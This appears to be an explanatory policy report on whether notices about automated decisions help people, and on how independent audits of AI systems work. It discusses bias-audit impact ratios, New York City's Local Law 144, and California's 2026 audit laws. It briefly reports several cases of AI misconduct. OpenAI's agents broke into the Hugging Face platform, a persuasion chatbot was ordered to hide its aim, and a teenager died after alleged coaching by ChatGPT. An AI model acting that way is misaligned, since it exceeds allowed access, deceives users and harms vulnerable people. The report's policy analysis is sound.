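> **More about the system.** At any time, you can select "My loan decision" in our email or call the toll-free number on this letter to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used.
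>
> **Your rights.** You can ask for the personal data we used and have us correct factual errors, such as a debt that is not yours. You cannot ask us to correct the score itself. You can also ask for a trained employee to review your file and reconsider the decision. That employee will have authority to change it. You can make either request through the same link or telephone number. If you correct an error and want a new decision, you also need to ask for a review.

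## Do notice and consent protect people?

A refusal letter like the one above helps a borrower only if the bank sends it, she sees it, understands it and acts on it, and her action changes the outcome. If every step worked for 80 percent of the people who reached it, the letter would help only about 33 in every 100 borrowers. Researchers have mostly tested these steps one at a time, using software licences, cookie banners and chatbots. Much less of the evidence comes from consequential decisions.

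### Finding the notice

New York City's hiring law requires employers to tell applicants when they use certain software, but researchers found notices from only 13 of 391 employers. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes per employer on its website, LinkedIn and Indeed. According to *Null Compliance* (2024), the students often found nothing, despite clicking through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for the audit report that the law also requires. Some employers put the information in a page footer, and others in a drop-down menu or a PDF. Several texts that students took for notices were statements that the employer did not use such software.

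Ordinary job seekers would probably do worse, because they may not know there is anything to look for, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out. But the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed to applicants. A missing notice also doesn't prove a violation, since the employer may not use software that the law covers. For the same reason, an applicant who finds no notice can't tell whether software will score her.

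### Reading it

Very few people read long terms and conditions. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 online software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part.

In another experiment, people signed up for NameDrop, a social network that researchers Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch had invented. Fortune (2016) reported that 74 percent skipped the privacy policy completely. The terms of service allowed NameDrop to share users' data with their employers and required a first-born child as payment. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* found that 98 percent of participants missed these clauses. The same researchers later tested 500 people aged 50 and over, according to Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social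 network terms of service*. Of these, 77.6 percent accepted the privacy policy without opening it, and those who opened it spent about 70 seconds on it.

People notice short labels much more often. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 97.8 percent of the people who saw a prominent AI label before and during a chat remembered it afterwards. So more applicants will probably notice Colorado's single line above the "submit" button than will read California's detailed notice.

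### How the design of a banner changes consent

People see cookie consent banners many times a day, which makes the banners easy to study. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin had US volunteers install a browser extension that randomly showed them one of six banner designs as they visited websites. The extension carried out their choices wherever it could, so the choices had real consequences.

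During a week of ordinary browsing, people shown a neutral cookie banner accepted all cookies 61 percent of the time. Hiding the "reject all" button behind an extra click reduced rejections by 9.4 percent in ordinary browsing and by 17.8 percent on websites the researchers had told people to visit. The colours and order of the options mattered much less. For example, greying out the options other than "accept all" raised acceptance by less than 2 percent.

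Many people simply closed the cookie banner. More than half of participants (52.2 percent) thought closing it would reject cookies, but most US websites treat it as acceptance. A company's records would therefore show consent from people who believed they had refused.

Farronato and colleagues also estimated what the banners cost people. A neutral banner took 7.34 seconds on average. If every website had one, they would take up about $4 of a person's time per week. In their model, replacing current US banners with the best design they considered was worth about $0.60 per person per week. Letting people choose once, in their browser settings, was worth about $3.70 more than the best banner, mainly because it saved time. These figures include people's time and their own preferences about tracking, but not any later harm from the data, such as a refused loan.

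Most people accepted cookies even when refusing was equally easy, so design does not explain all consent. A job applicant has much more to lose by refusing a face scan than someone refusing cookies on a recipe site, so she may agree however the form is designed.

### Telling people that they are dealing with AI

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in July 2026, the week before the EU's duty to tell people about chatbots took effect. They had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no label, another saw the prominent AI label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim.

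The conversation moved people's opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with the AI label, which is practically the same. Showing people the instructions cut the shift to 6.3 points.

The label may have failed because it gave people no new information, since at least 98 percent of each group knew they had talked with an AI. But an earlier experiment suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by AI. Without a label, only 31 percent thought an AI had written them. When a label named an "expert AI model" as the author, 94.6 percent believed it. The label therefore gave many readers new information, yet it did not significantly change how much the arguments persuaded them. The word "expert"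 might have offset some distrust of AI.

The style of advice can matter more than its stated source. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) wrote the same financial recommendations in the styles of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online community, and labelled the source correctly, incorrectly or not at all. Among 285 US adults, style affected judgments of the advice more broadly than the labels did. A company could therefore honestly label its advice as AI and still gain trust by having the AI write like a financial planner. However, the participants judged advice for fictional people and only said whether they would feel comfortable following it.

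What people say about an adviser may not match what they do. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how they split the money. The researchers truthfully told everyone who got advice whether it came from ChatGPT or a person, so the experiment can't show what effect the disclosure had.

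Disclosure can also have side effects. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, people trusted others less if those others admitted using AI, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. This gives deployers a reason not to disclose it. In another study, participants told a chatbot more about themselves when they believed it was human, according to Dolan (2025), *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*. An honest notice might therefore protect privacy by making people more guarded. But in a February 2026 opinion paper, two researchers warned that constantly reminding isolated people that they are talking to a chatbot could worsen their distress if they use it for company, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

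All of these experiments concern conversation, advice or trust, where someone who learns that an argument came from a machine can give it less weight. A loan applicant who learns that a machine will score her can't discount the score, because the bank decides how to use it. She can only apply elsewhere, opt out if the bank allows it, or challenge the result. Opting out may not help much. Steinhardt (2024) notes in *Opting out of AI Screening of Job Applications Comes with Risks* that a job seeker who refuses AI screening has no guarantee that a person will read her application.

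No published experiment appears to have compared wrongful refusals between real applicants for jobs, loans or housing who were given a notice about scoring software and those who were not, so it is unknown whether such notices reduce harm.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Before most of this research existed, the American law professors Schneider and Ben-Shahar (2010) reached a much harsher conclusion in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They reviewed evidence that laws requiring companies to disclose information neither inform people nor improve their decisions. They attributed this failure to the politics of passing such laws, the incentives of the companies that write the disclosures and, above all, readers' limited ability to use them. For example, a legislature can easily require another notice, but a company has no reason to make an unwelcome notice clear. Even when a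 notice is clear, readers have to divide their attention between it and all the others they receive.

They also argued that disclosure often harms the people it is supposed to help. This could happen if a legislature requires a notice about tenant-screening software and then considers the problem solved, or if a landlord answers a complaint by pointing to a form the tenant signed. Ben-Shahar (2014) wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015) urged policymakers instead to work out which problems need regulation and what kind would help.

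Critics thought this went too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* objects that the two professors ignored many situations in which disclosure seems to work. Bubb's *TMI?*, a review of their 2014 book, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question. The chatbot experiment supports the critics' objection. People reacted very differently to the same label once it came with the chatbot's instructions, so a disclosure rule that fails in one form may work in another.

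Another defence is that only a few people need to read a notice. If a minority of careful buyers avoid bad terms, companies may improve the terms for everyone. The software study counts against this, since one or two readers in 1,000 are probably too few to influence a company. A few journalists or regulators might have more effect, because they can publicise what they find or bring a case.

A disclosure rule can also change a company's behaviour before anyone reads the disclosure. One employer told the New York researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city because of the law. Nobody measured whether the process that replaced them was fairer to applicants.

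The professors' argument is strongest against notices that arrive before a decision, when most readers have nothing specific to check. It is weaker against letters that arrive after a refusal and name a debt, because readers know whether the debt is theirs and have a reason to care.

### Disputing a credit report

US lenders have sent letters like this for decades. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, federal law requires it to tell her, and she can then dispute errors with the credit bureau. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, studied how often disputes lead to corrections and gave the results in its *Report to Congress Under Section 319* (2015). The researchers randomly selected 1,001 consumers, helped them review their reports from the three national bureaus, and encouraged them to dispute any error that might affect their credit standing.

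| Result | People | Share of all participants |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one potentially important error | 262 | 26% |
| Had a report changed after a dispute | 206 | 21% |
| Had a credit score change as a result | 129 | 13% |
| Moved into a better risk tier | 52 | 5% |

About four in five people who found an error got a report changed, and one in five moved into a credit tier that might get them a cheaper car loan. A year later, bureaus had restored deleted negative information to the reports of only 2 of 202 people.

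This is the best evidence that giving people access to their data can lead to corrections. But every participant had a trained helper, and nobody had to receive a refusal letter, understand it and decide to act. The share of people who benefit from an ordinary letter is therefore probably much lower than in the study. The FTC also did not follow the participants to see whether they got loans or paid less for them.

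Some participants gave up even with help. The researchers later interviewed 121 people whose disputes had left at least one item unchanged. Of these, 84 still believed their reports were wrong, and half of the 84 planned to drop the matter. The most common reasons were that the error seemed unimportant or that they weren't interested in pursuing it, followed by lack of time. Forty percent of the 121 said the bureau had never told them it was leaving the item unchanged. More than half of those who remembered getting an answer said it came without an explanation.

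Job seekers are trying to get similar rights over hiring scores. In January 2026, some of them sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks applicants from 1 to 5 for employers. They argue that the company should follow the same federal law as credit bureaus, as Newser's *Job Seekers Sue Over AI Company's Screening Tech* (2026) reports. According to Built In, the employment law professor Pauline Kim expects "only limited transparency" even if they win, and thinks this would probably not be enough to make such systems fair.

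### What companies did after the BIPA lawsuits

If breaking a consent rule is expensive enough, the rule can affect even people who never read the form. Illinois passed BIPA, its biometric privacy law, after a bankrupt technology company's biometric database was sold. People made little use of the law for several years, according to Littler, a law firm that represents employers. In 2019, the Illinois Supreme Court confirmed in *Rosenbach* that people could sue without showing actual harm. The National Law Review reports that more than 1,500 suits followed. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over its photo-tagging feature, and TikTok's parent company agreed to pay $92 million.

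Some companies responded by collecting less biometric data. In Analysis Group's *Biometric Information Privacy Laws, Uncertainty, and Consumer Experience*, the academic Anja Lambrecht says that technology companies have switched off features based on image and voice recognition in Illinois and Texas to avoid costly lawsuits, and gives Google's Nest doorbell as an example. Switching off a doorbell's face recognition protects visitors' biometric data even if they have never heard of BIPA, but it also takes the feature away from homeowners who would have consented. The state's attorney general enforces Texas's biometric law, so the threat of private lawsuits probably doesn't fully explain why companies switched these features off.

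Most of the litigation had little to do with such products. In *Who Benefits from BIPA?*, a critical analysis from the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, Harger (2023) found that 88 percent of suits were disputes between workers and employers over biometric timekeeping, such as clocks that scan a fingerprint. An employer can respond to the risk of being sued by going back to swipe cards, so that it no longer holds its workers' fingerprints. It can also keep the same clock and add a consent form to the hiring papers, which satisfies the law but leaves it holding the same data.

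The suits therefore changed what some companies did, but the number of suits and the size of the settlements don't measure how many people were spared harm. To find out, researchers would have to compare identity theft, mistaken matches or other misuse in Illinois with the same problems in similar states, and no such comparison seems to exist.

### Harms that a notice cannot reveal

A notice works best when the affected person knows something the deployer doesn't, for example that a debt belongs to a stranger. It can't help her correct a mistake she can't see. If software misses a tumour on a scan, a patient who is told that the hospital used AI still has no way to find the tumour. She could ask for a second opinion, but so could every other patient, and she can't learn from the notice that she is the one who needs it.

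Some people never receive a decision they could challenge. If an employer's software shows a job advertisement mainly to men, a woman who would have applied gets no refusal and has no reason to ask for an explanation. Others, like the benefits claimant, understand the notice but have no alternative.

Even a detailed refusal letter can't show that a program scores a whole group, such as the self-employed, too low. Suppose a bank truthfully tells a self-employed woman that it refused her application because her income varies from month to month. Her data are correct, so she has nothing to dispute, even if the program gives too much weight to varying income.

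## How does independent testing work, and who may do it?

Independent testers can look for faults that affect whole groups and can't be seen in a refusal letter. What they find depends on the kind of test and on how much the developer or deployer lets them see. The table lists four common tests, from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Test | What testers need | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
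| Accuracy on held-back data | Queries to the system, and past cases with known outcomes | Performance on people missing from those cases |
| Bias audit | Records of outcomes, with each person's sex, race or other group | Whether the system selected the right people within each group |
| Test in the place of use | Live cases, the staff who handle them, and later outcomes | Most rare faults, and faults at other sites |
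| Audit of controls | Internal documents and interviews with staff | Faults that the organisation's own procedures do not look for |

### What outsiders get to see

Testers with query access can only send inputs to a system and record the outputs. That can be enough to expose a pattern. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an audit in the 1980s found that American Airlines' flight-booking program put the company's own flights at the top of every search, even when they were longer or more expensive. Anyone who ran enough searches could have seen this, but the results would not have shown whether the company intended it. The company's president later told a congressional investigation that it was intentional. Queries become less informative when a decision depends on many factors. In college admissions, for example,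 it is nearly impossible to work out from outputs alone how much essays, grades and extracurricular activities each contributed.

Testers with access to a model's internals can examine its code, training data and weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. They might find that the loan program's training data included very few self-employed borrowers. Records of how the developer built the program and how the bank uses it can show whether anyone already knew about the problem.

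Deeper access helps testers avoid missed faults and false alarms, but it also gives more people the chance to leak trade secrets or personal data. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

### Accuracy on held-back data

To measure accuracy, testers need cases that the developer kept out of training. A lending program can pick up quirks of the loans it was trained on, such as a run of defaults in one town, so it is usually more accurate on those loans than on new ones.

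Suppose testers run 10,000 held-back loans through the program and compare its predictions with what the borrowers did. Its predictions are correct for 92 percent of the 9,000 employees and 65 percent of the 1,000 self-employed people, which makes its overall accuracy 89.3 percent. That figure looks good, but it doesn't show that the program is much less accurate for self-employed people. The testers can find this problem only if they know which borrowers were self-employed.

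The test can't cover people the bank refused, since they have no loans to check. If the bank used to reject most self-employed applicants, the held-back loans will include only the self-employed borrowers it considered safest. Whoever supplies the loans can also make the program look better than it is by choosing easy cases.

### Bias audits and the impact ratio

A bias audit compares outcomes across groups. New York City's hiring law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain screening software unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the auditor must calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The auditor mainly needs records of past applicants and may never use the software.

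The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a program selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women for interview:

- Men's selection rate: 200 / 1,000 = 20%
- Women's selection rate: 150 / 1,000 = 15%
- Women's impact ratio: 15% / 20% = 0.75

This is below the common benchmark of 0.80. The program would have had to select 160 women to reach the benchmark and 200 to match the men's rate.

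The benchmark, known as the "four-fifths rule", comes from guidelines that US federal agencies issued in 1978 to help them decide which hiring practices deserved a closer look. It is a convenient cut-off, and nobody has shown that discrimination starts there. New York City's guidance doesn't set it as a pass mark.

The ratio also depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 60 percent for women and 75 percent for men give exactly 0.80, although the gap affects 15 women in every 100. Rates of 1 percent and 1.5 percent give 0.67, although the gap affects only one woman in 200. Comparing rejection rates instead of selection rates makes the gap in the worked example look smaller. The program rejects 85 percent of women and 80 percent of men, so women are only about 6 percent more likely to be rejected.

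Small samples can produce alarming ratios by chance. If a program selects 4 of 20 men and 3 of 20 women, the ratio is again 0.75, but selecting one more woman would raise it to 1.00. Even if everyone had the same 17.5 percent chance of selection, the program would select different numbers from two groups of 20 about five times in six. With 1,000 people in each group, a gap as large as 200 selected to 150 would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000.

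A large sample can show a real difference that the benchmark misses. If a program selects 2,000 of 10,000 men and 1,800 of 10,000 women for interviews, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.90, which comfortably passes the benchmark. But 200 fewer women than men get interviews, a gap that chance would almost never produce.

New York City lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which is a crude way to deal with small samples. An auditor could omit a group of 700 from an audit of 40,000 applicants, even though 700 is enough for a useful comparison, but would have to include a group of 10 in an audit of 500. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that the rule lets auditors drop groups such as Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, who make up far less than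 2 percent of the city's population.

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for Eticas, a company that sells bias audits, but they acknowledge that the required audit does not test whether a system judges people correctly. A program that picked the best-qualified 20 percent of men and a random 20 percent of women would have equal selection rates and therefore a perfect ratio of 1.00.

Auditors also depend on data from the company they are auditing. The city doesn't say which period or place the data must come from, and the population breakdowns in some published audits made the two authors suspect that the applicants were not from New York. They suggest that regulators rerun a small random share of audited systems, with the developer and auditor present, to check that the data were genuine.

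### Tests in the place of use

Hiring software handles only one step in hiring. An audit of its rankings can show which applicants it ranked highest, but not who got an offer after the interviews. Testing a system where it will be used, with real staff, equipment and cases, covers more of the process. A program that matches passport photos well may do badly with images from a camera above a dim entrance. Washington's facial recognition law requires agencies to run this kind of test before they use a system for important decisions.

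The bank could give the program's scores to loan officers in only half of its branches. Testers could then compare the two halves to see whether the scores changed decisions and, a year or more later, whether the extra refusals fell on people likely to repay. They might also discover, by watching the officers, that some misread the scores.

Tests like this are slow, and the results may not apply to another bank. They also tend to miss rare faults. If a fault affects one application in 10,000, a test of 2,000 applications has about an 18 percent chance of including an affected application. Staff may also work more carefully while testers are watching.

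### Audits of controls

An audit of controls examines how an organisation manages its system. Auditors might ask who at the bank handles complaints about scores, whether anyone retests the program after an update, and whether staff follow the written policy. They work mostly from documents and interviews, though they may also need access to the model's internals to check that the documents are accurate.

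Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies building frontier models undergo audits of the whole organisation as well as technical tests. They describe four levels of assurance, from lower levels at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them to a highest level at which auditors could rule out significant deception. The best current practice reaches only the first level, and the top two are not yet feasible. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the system changes enough to undermine them, which can happen within days or weeks.

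A bank with sensible policies and diligent staff could pass an audit of controls and still underrate self-employed applicants if no policy requires anyone to compare them with employed applicants.

### What makes a tester independent?

Even a skilled tester with full access may go easy on a client. New York City disqualifies auditors who work for the employer or the software's vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a significant financial interest in either company. But the employer or the vendor chooses the auditor, and the city keeps no list of approved auditors, so a company can compare proposals and pick the firm that plans to look least closely. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms for audits so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

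Conflicts of interest that come from payment are harder to fix. An auditor who owns no shares in a client still has a reason to please it, because the client can hire someone else next year. Companies can also give testers support other than fees. When the nonprofit METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, it used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on the website of California state senator Jerry McNerney. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for the leading AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments. Testers would then no longer depend on the company they were testing, but they would still depend on the industry unless contributions were compulsory.

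A company might also dismiss an auditor who starts to find problems. US companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose when they change financial auditors, as well as certain disagreements with those auditors, which makes it harder to dismiss one quietly. A similar rule for AI audits would cost companies little.

The tester also needs some control over publishing the results, because if only the company can release the report, it can withhold an unfavourable one. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that outside evaluators of frontier models should publish their own reviews and be free to criticise the developer's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information.

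Finally, testing helps only if someone acts on what the tester finds. New York City's hiring law requires employers to publish a summary of their bias audit but doesn't require them to act on the results. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the software, unless a separate law against discrimination prohibited it.

### California's two audit laws of 2026

On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on who may audit AI. One of them, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law on AI. A university lab that queries a hiring program to see whether it favours men would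 probably not have to register.

A registered auditor may not evaluate its own work. It also may not assign anyone to an audit who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, was responsible for the subject of the audit. Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the law would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit, but under the final version an auditor can start negotiating the day after finishing. Brundage and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for moves in either direction between client and auditor, since the hope of a future job can influence an auditor as much as loyalty to a former employer.

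The law doesn't require the agency to test auditors' skills before registering them. Registration may also be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the bill to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 auditors had to cover the lower figure through fees, each would pay $50,000 a year, which might deter small firms.

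SB 813 creates a more selective status, the independent verification organisation (IVO). According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the same agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for becoming one. It must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise and can stay independent of the companies they assess. Those companies may pay IVOs at market rates, but payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing IVOs.

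Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires any company to have its AI audited. SB 813 states this expressly, and Senator McNerney's office calls the bill a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. If a company commissions an audit under AB 1405, the auditor must give it a report listing the deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them. AB 1405 does not require the company to fix them, publish the report or send it to the state. Illinois went further in July 2026 by requiring annual outside audits of major frontier developers, as Fox-Sowell (2026) reports in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*.

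### The dispute over the two laws

In a letter of August 25, the Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, argued that the two bills were premature because California had no general requirement for private companies to audit their AI and had not decided which uses needed audits or what auditors should examine. It also warned that California's criteria could diverge from international standards, and that the state might designate organisations that had never done a comparable assessment. It preferred impact assessments and risk management programs, which companies can run themselves.

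Supporters could point to several earlier California bills that would have required audits but either lost that requirement or did not become law. Other business groups that opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said auditors needed credentials, independence rules and clear standards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits. On this view, the state has to establish who is qualified to audit before it can sensibly require audits.

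Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, supported both bills in June. It wanted the state to set goals such as safety and privacy, and independent experts to check whether AI systems met them. This argument applies less well to the final law, because in August legislators removed the commission that would have written the standards.

The industry's complaint about timing weakened somewhat the day after Newsom signed the two laws, when he signed a third that does require audits. Its complaint about qualifications is stronger because SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an IVO, though the agency could still add one.

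The trade group also objected to a clause that makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. It feared that companies would feel obliged to buy audits to protect themselves in court. That could well happen, and it may be SB 813's strongest practical effect. OpenAI belongs to the group but supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

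### Child-safety audits of companion chatbots

The third law, SB 1119, covers companion chatbots, which can meet people's social needs and sustain a relationship across conversations. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what Sen. Stephen Padilla's office describes as coaching by ChatGPT. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) calls it the only US law that requires independent child-safety audits of these products.

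According to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that lets children use its companion chatbot must have an audit by January 1, 2029, or before it first releases the chatbot, whichever is later. It needs another audit every two years and before any major change that its own risk assessment links to greater danger for children. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption partly addresses a complaint in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* that an earlier version would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

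These are audits of controls, in which the auditor checks whether the company has policies that meet the law's requirements, such as a procedure for users at risk of suicide, and whether it follows them. The company must provide the documents that the auditor reasonably needs, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The audit report must document how the company's safety measures were tested. The law does not expressly require the auditor to talk to the chatbot, so an auditor could confirm that a company has a suicide-prevention procedure without testing it by posing as a distressed 14-year-old.

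The company chooses and pays the auditor. It sends a summary of the audit report to the attorney general, who can obtain the full version only "for cause". The company posts a less detailed summary on its website, so parents will have to rely on the company's own account of what the auditor found.

The rules on auditors' independence may not cover some of the first audits. SB 1119 had its own detailed rules in case AB 1405 failed, but AB 1405 became law, so a shorter version applies, which leaves the matter mostly to AB 1405. AB 1405's rules bind only registered auditors, and registration becomes compulsory on January 1, 2029, the day the first audits are due. A company that finishes its audit in 2028 might therefore be able to use an unregistered auditor. SB 1119 would still require that auditor to be an "independent third-party", but the shorter version does not define the term.

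SB 1119 does not expressly require a company to fix the problems an auditor reports. But if the report shows that the company broke the law's safety rules, public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

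## Does independent testing make systems fairer or safer?

An independent test reduces harm only if someone carries it out, it detects the fault, and the company fixes the fault. In New York City, few employers have published the bias audits that the city's hiring law requires, and many published audits use poor data. Face-analysis and facial recognition software improved after public tests, though better technology probably explains much of the improvement. The best evidence on how to get honest audits comes from pollution control in India.

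### New York City's Local Law 144

New York's city council passed Local Law 144 in late 2021, and it took effect in July 2023 after the city delayed it twice. The law requires annual bias audits of software used in hiring and promotion, published summaries of the audits, and notices telling candidates which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Job seekers cannot sue under the law.

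The Cornell students who searched for notices from 391 employers also looked for audits. According to *Null Compliance*, only 18 of the employers (5 percent) had posted an audit, and 11 of those had also posted a notice. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, only 14 had posted an audit.

A missing audit, like a missing notice, doesn't prove that an employer broke the law. An employer needs an audit only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Two employers could use the same program and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

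There are other innocent or partly innocent explanations. An employer might not have heard of the law, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have posted its audit somewhere the students did not look. The researchers call this situation "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count only the employers that comply.

Some employers probably did withhold audits. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of covered software and then declined to post them. Withholding an audit can be rational, because a low impact ratio could help a rejected applicant build a discrimination case. Such a case can cost much more than the fines for not posting, which come to at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. One employer took down an audit that showed impact ratios below the common benchmark of 0.80. It did not answer when the researchers asked about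 it, and it may have stopped using the software.

*Auditing Work* (2024), an interview study of 16 auditors and other people involved with the law, attributes part of the problem to industry lobbying, which narrowed the definition of covered software until most companies considered their tools exempt. Auditors also struggled to get data from employers and vendors, and they disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor.

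### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. This took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

Of these audits, 53 percent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is roughly compatible with the Cornell result, where only 9 of 386 ratios were below 0.80. The Cornell reports contained about 30 ratios each, since auditors have to compare every combination of sex and race. If each ratio had a 2.3 percent chance of falling below 0.80, about half of such reports would contain at least one ratio that low. So the 53 percent doesn't mean that half of the audited programs discriminate, and some of the low ratios probably reflect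 chance in small groups.

A high ratio isn't much reassurance either, because applicants often decline to state their race or sex. In 83 percent of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program selects 200 of 1,000 men and 180 of 1,000 women, and another 500 applicants did not state their sex. Leaving out the 500 gives women an impact ratio of 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far such a ratio could move if everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

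- If all 500 were women and the program rejected all of them, women's selection rate would be 180 / 1,500 = 12%, and their ratio would be 12% / 20% = 0.60.
- If all 500 were women and the program selected all of them, women's selection rate would be 680 / 1,500 = 45%, and their ratio would be about 2.3.

Under the pessimistic assumption, which the researchers acknowledge is extreme, 70 percent of the ratios in the study could have been below 0.80. That share fell to 28 percent when they instead assumed that people with missing data were spread across groups in the same proportions as everyone else.

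The law allows an employer with too few real records to use made-up "test data" in its audit, and 16 percent of the reports used it. Some of this data shows nothing about how the software treats people. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. In another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

Audits of real applicants can also be uninformative, because the law lets employers that use the same software pool their records. An applicant reading an employer's audit usually can't tell how many of the records came from that employer. Two employers might set different cut-off scores on the same program, so one could have a ratio of 0.70 even if the pooled ratio is 0.90. Gerchick and colleagues also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. All of these reports came from one auditor,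 DCI Consulting Group, and pooling could explain why the results matched.

Employers are supposed to repeat the audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the law's first two years that called its enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential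 violations.

Those 17 problems may not come from 17 different companies, and nobody has established that each was a violation. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the problems concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way employers posted the results. Both work for DCI, which sells audits under the law. All 32 companies were on the list because they had published an audit, so the comparison doesn't cover employers that published none.

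The state auditors also tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 line. In 75 percent of the calls, the complaint never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

The department replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked the resources to do more than follow up complaints. The first argument is weak because few job seekers know whether software scored them, and most who called to complain would have been sent elsewhere. The department accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. For example, it promised to consult the city's technology office and to ask employers to demonstrate their software. But it would not look into why it received so few complaints, set up a process to search for violations that no one had reported, or commit to investigating all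 17 of the problems the state auditors had found.

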